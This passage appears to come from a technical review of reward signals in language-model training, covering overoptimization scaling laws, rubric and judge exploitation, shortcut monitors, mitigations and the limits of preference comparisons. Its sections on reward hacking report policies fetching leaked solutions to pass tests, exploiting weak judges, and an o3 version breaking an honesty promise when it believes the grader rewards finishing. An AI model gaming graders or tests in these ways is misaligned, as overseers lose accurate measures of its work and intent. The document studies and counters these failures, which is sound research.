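$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times P(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the comment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $P(c \mid x, y)$ is how likely answer $y$ is to receive that comment. Suppose the original model answers well 10% of the time, and a reviewer calls 80% of the good answers and 5% of the others "correct and clear". Of the answers with that comment, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, are good. A model that has learned this relationship perfectly will answer well 64% of the time when given the comment, without ever having received a reward.

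A second stage repeats the process with the model's own answers. The model answers a prompt that includes praise, and a reviewer comments on the answer. The model then trains on that answer with the reviewer's comment in front of it instead of the praise, even if the comment is critical.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5-nano as the reviewer, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. The GRPO scores also came from GPT-5-nano rather than a program that checks the answers, so this compares two uses of the same reviewer. Accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. The model had clearly learned what the comments meant, and training on bad answers hadn't prevented it from giving good ones.

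Luo and colleagues used the reviewer's scores to decide which comments counted as praise, and kept only questions on which the model had given both right and wrong answers, but no score entered the update itself. The comments could also be fairly crude. Accuracy was 32.8% when the reviewer imitated ordinary users' casual remarks and 35.3% when it wrote in a professional style, under the same settings.

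The policy has to be able to connect the comments with features of an answer, and the comments have to be honest. If the reviewer in the example above also praised 40% of the poor answers, only 18% of the praised answers would be good, and asking for praise would achieve little. Praise can also refer to the wrong quality. When some comments praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer approved of them, and training shortened them further. The team had to remove comments about length to stop answers from getting shorter.

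## How rewards fail under optimization and what repairs them

The shrinking answers in Luo and colleagues' experiment are an example of how a sensible signal can become harmful when training optimizes it for long enough. Researchers first measured this effect carefully in preference-based training.

### Optimizing against a learned reward model

Tracking how a proxy reward diverges from true quality requires measuring both at many stages of training, which would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold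 model.

They optimized in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both ways, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This decline is called overoptimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy. The gain in gold score then follows

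$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, true quality peaks at $d$ = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d$ = 5 the whole gain has disappeared. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

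Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true score is

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of true score}}{\text{variance of true score} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If true quality does fall, the errors follow some other pattern, such as being larger for the unusual answers that optimization favors.

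Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original policy worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve true quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

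DPO trains without a separate reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so it can't do more than identify the best of those. Similarly, a policy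 that may move only a KL divergence of K from the original can't gain more than someone choosing the best of $e^K$ draws. Whichever limit is lower applies, so the gain is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log M\}}$$

The exact bound also includes the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Collecting more preferences helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by 41%. The distance a policy can usefully move also grows with log M, and moving further risks overoptimization. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the square-root form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

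### Shortcuts past tests and judges

Rewards from test suites avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a policy can still pass tests without doing the intended work. *The Verification Horizon* measures how often this happens. The Qwen team reviewed a Qwen-Turbo model's behavior during training, after removing known leaks from the coding environments, such as later versions of a project that contained the fix. Attempts to interfere with the tests succeeded less often than average, so training no longer reinforced them. But 4.3% of rollouts retrieved material containing the solution. These passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts, so training still reinforced searching for answers.

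The team therefore added a behavior monitor that compares the record of each rollout, including commands, network access and the files the policy opened, with a list of suspicious patterns. Training penalizes the tokens involved in any match. A reviewer agent periodically inspects recent rollouts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and recurring new shortcuts are added to the list.

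| Average over three SWE-bench benchmarks | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, because it passed more often. Late in that model's training, the share of clean successes dropped sharply while the pass rate stayed high, much as the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

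The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the same kind of monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement. Any shortcut the monitor misses counts as a clean success. The first model might also have achieved some of its flagged successes without the shortcut, in which case 40.22% understates its ability. Still, the monitor would have to miss many shortcuts to account for the monitored model's 20-point lead in clean successes.

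Language-model judges have different weaknesses, such as the static judges' preference for longer code that policies exploited in *The Verification Horizon*.

### Criteria that a weak judge credits wrongly

A rubric seems harder to exploit than a single overall rating because each criterion is specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions with rubrics. In each field, they ran the same training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the Qwen model's answers for evaluation, not training.

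Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and checked them with the panel:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

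With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score leveled off. By the end, about two thirds of what the medical policy newly got credit for was wrong. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced similar results.

This was hard to predict from a test of the judges before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited only about 10%. But the policy learns mainly from criteria whose verdicts change, and wrong verdicts were much more common among those.

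The exploitation rate can also rise when the policy isn't exploiting anything. Some criteria gain credit by chance whenever the policy writes a new answer, and once real improvement slows, these accidental credits make up a larger share of the new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end and reached 0.316.

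The team used GPT-5.4 to describe all 53,447 wrong credits and sorted them into three types. A rubric for the question about sodium bicarbonate could suffer from each of them:

- In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a judge might credit "recommends about 150 and explains why" to an answer that gives no explanation.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. An answer that recommends a small first dose might get credit for warning about overcorrection, although it never mentions the risk.
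- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something too general or merely related. It might credit a remark about monitoring the patient when the criterion requires repeated measurements of blood acidity.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting a criterion into its parts should therefore help both weak and strong judges, at least with the first type of error.

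A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculated how probable those answers would have been without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\big]$$

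Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ moves toward 0.

In all four runs, Δ closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The training judge's own reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Δ probably works because a policy shown the criteria produces answers aimed at meeting them, whereas a policy trained on a weak judge's errors drifts toward answers that only appear to meet them. A developer can therefore use Δ to decide when to stop training without paying for a stronger judge.

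### Which biases a policy finds first

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds one known bias at a time. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus.

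A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found and exploited the bias in six of eight runs, but it took between 68 and 478 steps. The timing followed how the feature was related to good answers early in training. The team measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the results were:

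| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

If good answers often contain a feature, training toward those answers also makes the feature more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus for it often enough to learn from it. Six cases can't establish a general law, but this pattern would explain why excessive length is such a frequent problem, since longer answers are often more complete. It also suggests that developers should check a judge first for biases toward features that are common in good answers.

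A bias that takes longer to find can still do more damage. On HealthBench, training with the ordinary judge raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks may not reveal such a loss. A policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, but its score barely changed on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. That model may also favor self-praise.

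### When the rubric itself is incomplete

The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but the trained policy still seemed to get worse in other ways. In medicine, the three panel judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

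On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). Overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak judge, so a strong judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The trained policy did best in science with the strong judge, where it won only 37.6% of comparisons.

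The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

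The imbalance is hard to avoid because people can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. An answer to the bicarbonate question could recommend the right dose, explain it, and then add three wrong statements about potassium without losing any points. If one addition in five happens to match a criterion, adding more text raises the score on average.

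This evidence comes from language models' preferences, and the judges without a rubric may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. The study also shows only a correlation between longer answers and lower ratings. The rise in false claims is more worrying, because nobody wants those. It also casts some doubt on HealthBench as a check on rubric training, since 76% of its weight goes to criteria that require an answer to include something. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench even as the judges without a rubric came to prefer the original model.

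The policy's own probabilities did not reveal the problem here. In both runs with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until near the end of training. Δ measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can expose a judge's mistakes but not anything the rubric omits.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

The simplest repair makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria. Rewards for all answers in a group use the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

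Suppose one answer leads another by 5 points, and half the criteria are dropped at random. If the whole lead comes from a single criterion worth 5 points, such as one for a tidy summary, the lead is 5 points half the time and zero otherwise. If it comes from five criteria worth a point each, the lead is usually 2 or 3 points and rarely disappears. The average lead is 2.5 points in both cases, so dropout doesn't change what training favors on average, but it makes the signal less steady for an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. The team offers this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

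They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers on two other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The next table gives Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

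| Model and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in eleven of these twelve comparisons and made no difference in the other. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller gains could be chance. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than no dropout on the 8B medical run, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

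Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Its peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but identifying the peak requires either a trusted judge, which cost about twenty times as much here, or a warning sign such as Δ.

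Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three such criteria are each dropped independently with 50% probability, all three are gone only one time in eight, so the policy usually still gets rewarded for the same trick. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which improved scores further in both fields and at every model size.

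Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric alone, so it can't supply a missing criterion. In October 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, proposed looking for the gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, attacks and repairs each rubric in turn:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect.
2. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
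3. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and another model checks that the valid criteria have survived.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

In one example, the question is about the capital of France, and an answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the city's name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

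Rubric accuracy was measured as how often a rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score, with ties counting as half. Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that contained them. A concrete answer matters because the verifier can check whether the rubric really misses the defect. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (an average of 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

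The team then trained three small Qwen models with these rubrics on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor. Without the length adjustment, the best earlier method was slightly ahead (40.0% against 39.6%), probably because its answers gained more from their length.

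These experiments provide indirect evidence about reward hacking. They compare final scores but don't track the training reward and a trusted score over time, so they can't show whether the usual decline was delayed or prevented. The attacker is also a different model from the policy and tries each rubric only a few times, while the policy makes thousands of attempts during training. RubricArmor can close only the gaps the attacker finds. If the judge that confirms the defects is mistaken, its error becomes part of the rubric.

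### Updating the verifier along with the policy

Dropout and RubricArmor use a rubric written before training, but new weaknesses may appear only after the policy has changed. The Qwen team argues that the verifier should therefore evolve with the policy. At first, the verifier's scores guide the policy well. Once the policy becomes too capable for the verifier, it starts to exploit the verifier's errors or gets the same score for every response, and developers have to improve the verifier before training can progress further.

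The behavior monitor follows this plan, since its list of patterns grows as the policy tries new shortcuts. But the team compared the updated monitor only with having no monitor, so a fixed list might have achieved most of the improvement. *DR Tulu* provides a cleaner test because it compares changing rubrics with the original rubrics alone, and it found an advantage of at most two points. The two results are compatible, since the monitor study mainly measures the benefit of catching shortcuts at all, while *DR Tulu* measures only the benefit of keeping the criteria up to date.

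Each round of updates to the verifier also makes the remaining problems harder to find. When training penalizes every shortcut on a list, the only shortcuts that still earn reward are the ones that the monitor and its reviewer both miss. Developers therefore need a test that plays no part in training, such as occasional human review, to know whether the updated verifier still measures the right thing.

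Sometimes a different kind of reward works better than a stricter version of the old one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behavior. The policy exploited the first reward by producing alarming findings, and the second by stating conclusions it hadn't established, even though the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

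They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this approach proved more robust. Perhaps an unsupported conclusion is easier to notice next to a report that gives evidence. The best version of the auditor also spent half its training on models with nothing to find, because auditors trained without such cases raised too many false alarms. Its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for those of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

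### Models that learn to please graders

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., November 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, examined this in environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. The researchers gave a model information about ways to hack rewards, through additional training documents or a prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. They report that learning to hack the rewards can lead to severe misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions in situations unrelated to the original tasks. Because the researchers told the model about the hacks, the result doesn't show how often a model would discover them on its own.

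One possible explanation is that such a model learns to aim at satisfying whoever grades it. This is hard to observe, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do the task well behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It trains two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, the more the model is seeking reward.

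Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
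|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise about 87% of the time, so it was already acting as if finishing the task was what counted.

To check whether the later model simply responds more strongly to anything it learns from documents, the team also ran 14 coding tests that set the preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. The influence of those preferences changed little during training, while the grader's influence grew. Explicitly training a model to hack rewards had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this increased the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

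The o3 versions are not the released product, and the increase varied across tests. But the result is a problem for the repairs described above, because it concerns a model that scores well. Better criteria and stronger judges narrow the gap between what the grader rewards and what developers want. They can't penalize a model for aiming at the grader's approval as long as its answers are good, and such a model may behave quite differently when it treats a task as ungraded. Højmark and colleagues note that it could also do well on safety tests for the same reason.

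Variety in training may make this more likely. A skill such as writing database queries earns reward only on some tasks, but working out what the grader rewards is useful on all of them. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea in a simple simulation, where reasoning about reward came to dominate if the training tasks were varied enough, even when it was very rare at the start. Developers usually add more kinds of tasks and graders so that a policy can't rely on the flaws of any single one. If the simulation's result also holds for large models, this would make narrow tricks less useful but strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Measurements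 based on it could help researchers test arguments like this one, which are still mostly qualitative.

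## What preference comparisons can and cannot teach

When Rosu and Wang trained their auditor, a judge that compared two investigations gave a more robust reward than one that graded each investigation on its own. But a comparison records only which answer is better, not by how much. The size of the difference matters whenever a policy has to get worse on some prompts to get better on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Training was making trade-offs between examples, and the preference data contained no information about which trade-offs were worth making.

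### A compromise that loses the vote

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three prompts and three strategies (general ways of answering). The table uses one set of values that fits their example.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Points from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

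Suppose the policy can't tell the three prompts apart before it answers, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. C is the best choice, with a total of 2.6. Now suppose training uses only the rankings, and a strategy gets 2 points for coming first on a prompt, 1 for second and 0 for last. Under this voting rule, the Borda count, A wins.

If C were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the best choice. No method that uses only comparisons can choose correctly in both cases.

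Zhao and colleagues build on earlier work showing that standard preference-based training amounts to a Borda count in this situation. If people compare every pair of strategies on every prompt, A wins four of its six comparisons, C wins three and B wins two, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank them in that order.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three, no scores fit exactly. Given the A–C and C–B results, the model would predict that A beats B 80% of the time, but the true figure is 67%. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs people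 see. If nobody compares A with C, the two get the same score, because each beats B two times in three.

The difficulty disappears if the policy can tell the prompts apart. It can use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3. The comparisons are enough to find this solution because they show which strategy is best on each prompt.

### How much a policy can lose

Zhao and colleagues generalize the example by treating training as an election. The prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Prompts that the model represents in the same way form a district and have to share a choice of strategy. C is a compromise candidate because it works well for every prompt but isn't the best strategy for any of them.

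The analogy rests on a simplified picture of training, in which a model learns a fixed set of strategies from its original training on text and later training changes only which strategy it applies to which prompt. To support this picture, Zhao and colleagues cite findings that reasoning behaviors already appear in models before reinforcement learning, that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that models improve even when they imitate flawed reasoning. If later training also creates new abilities, the analysis doesn't cover them.

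Their theorem applies to any original model and any method that learns only from comparisons. For some set of values, the trained policy must fall short of the best one available by a factor that grows with the number of strategies $m$:

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value after training}} \;\geq\; \text{constant} \times \sqrt{m}$$

This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, and the method can request new ones during training. It also doesn't depend on people disagreeing, which earlier work identified as a source of such losses. It does require that prompts far outnumber strategies or internal representations, so that the model can't learn the right strategy for each prompt separately.

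A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the prompts in one district fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favorite strategy. Whatever the policy has learned, it must use at least one of the ten favorites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that strategy is worth 1 to the group that favors it, while the group's other options are worth almost nothing. The other nine groups get about 0.01 from any strategy. These values are consistent with the same rankings, so the policy could not have learned them from the comparisons.

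A policy that always used the neglected strategy would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.109. The trained policy averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.019, which is nearly six times worse. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

This is a worst case because the values are chosen to make the method fail, based on what it has learned, and because prompts are assigned to groups at random. As a result, nothing about a prompt indicates which strategy suits it, whereas real prompts that look alike usually call for similar answers. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for learning from comparisons, but it doesn't show that losses of this size are common.

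Whitfill and Slocum have a simpler proof that needs no assumptions about strategies. Suppose one model gives the better medical answer to one prompt, and another model gives the better-written answer to a second prompt. Two developers may agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons but want different models, so no algorithm that receives only the comparisons can satisfy both. The proof doesn't measure how much worse the wrong model would be.

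### Why careful reasoning can lose

Zhao and colleagues think the problem is especially serious for backtracking, in which a model stops to check or redo an earlier step. Models can't reliably tell when a check is needed, so those that reason well check often. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten reasoning problems, the vast majority of backtracking was unnecessary. That makes backtracking a compromise, slightly worse than a direct answer on most problems and much better on a few.

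Suppose the direct approach solves eight problems out of ten and backtracking solves all ten. On the eight that both solve, people prefer the direct answer because it is shorter, so the direct approach wins the comparisons 8 to 2. A verifiable reward of one point per solved problem would give backtracking 10 points and the direct approach 8.

To test whether judges dislike backtracking, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each of 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. They then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that didn't, and Gemini 2.0 Pro chose between them in place of a human annotator. When its instructions resembled those that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors, it preferred the direct answer in 78% of the MATH pairs. On LiveBench, it preferred the direct answer in 52% of pairs and the backtracking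 one in 41%. With a brief instruction to pick the better response, it preferred the direct answer in 94% of MATH pairs and 70% of LiveBench pairs. Length explains only part of this preference, because direct answers still won most comparisons when the researchers paired the shortest answer of each kind.

Both answers in every pair were correct, so the experiment left out problems where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. It shows that a language-model judge prefers answers that leave out checking when it wouldn't change the result, which is reasonable when judging any single answer. It doesn't measure how much backtracking a policy would lose after training on ordinary comparisons, where some direct answers would be wrong.

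The argument also suggests why preference-based training has worked well for instruction following and safety. If a clear, polite answer is the best response to most individual prompts, it wins most comparisons and also has the highest total value.

### Recovering the size of a preference

Real comparisons contain something that the error-free ones in the theorem lack, which is inconsistency. If 95% of people prefer one answer to another, the difference is probably larger than if 55% do. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this to turn preference learning into ordinary reinforcement learning. Their procedure sits between the people and the learning algorithm:

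1. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons made so far.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a rollout, the procedure checks whether these functions roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns that reward without asking anyone.
3. If they don't, people compare the rollout with a fixed reference rollout many times.
4. The procedure converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

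Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rollout that beats the reference 80% of the time has a reward log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the reference's. Wang and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm needs no more rollouts than it would if it received the rewards directly. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the result must be, not on the number of rollouts.

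This result is compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that a known formula links differences in reward to the probability of each choice, and that this probability keeps changing noticeably as the difference grows. They show that the best policy can be impossible to identify without either assumption.

Suppose that people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. A policy that leads to outcomes 1 and 3 equally often averages −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second. A policy that always leads to outcome 2 averages 0 under both, so the comparisons don't determine which policy is better. Zhao and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be large even when the comparisons are error-free, as they are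 here.

Not knowing the formula that links rewards to choices is a problem even when the choices are noisy. Suppose people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, outcome 2 to outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 in 90.3%. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but another formula fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Under the first set of rewards, a gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is better than a certain outcome 2 only if the chance of outcome 1 is above 62%. Under the second, the threshold is 60%. (The published proof has the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round.) At 61%, the best choice depends on which formula is right, which can't be determined from the data, though the wrong choice would lose little reward in this example.

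Zhao and colleagues show that the cost can be much higher, even if the formula is known and is a version of the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, the probability depends on the ratio of two values instead of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}$$

The ratio formula divides an answer's value by the sum of both answers' values, so answers worth 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90% preference for the better one, and so do answers worth 0.009 and 0.001. The standard formula would give 69% for the first pair and 50.2% for the second, which shows that the second choice hardly matters. With the ratio formula, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies rather than its square root.

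The two formulas are the same if the standard model's reward is the logarithm of the value $u$. The dispute is therefore about what people's choices reveal, and the choices alone can't show which description is right. Under the standard formula, comparisons leave only each prompt's zero point unknown, which doesn't affect which policy is best. If developers want to maximize the average of $u$, comparisons instead leave a multiplier for each prompt unknown, and that multiplier determines how much the prompt counts in the average.

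Even if the standard formula is correct, large differences in reward are hard to measure. If one answer is better by 8 units, people will choose the worse one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and if it is better by 10, about once in 22,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of comparisons their method needs can grow exponentially as the range of rewards widens. Preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but only on the assumption that people's inconsistency means the same thing in all of them.

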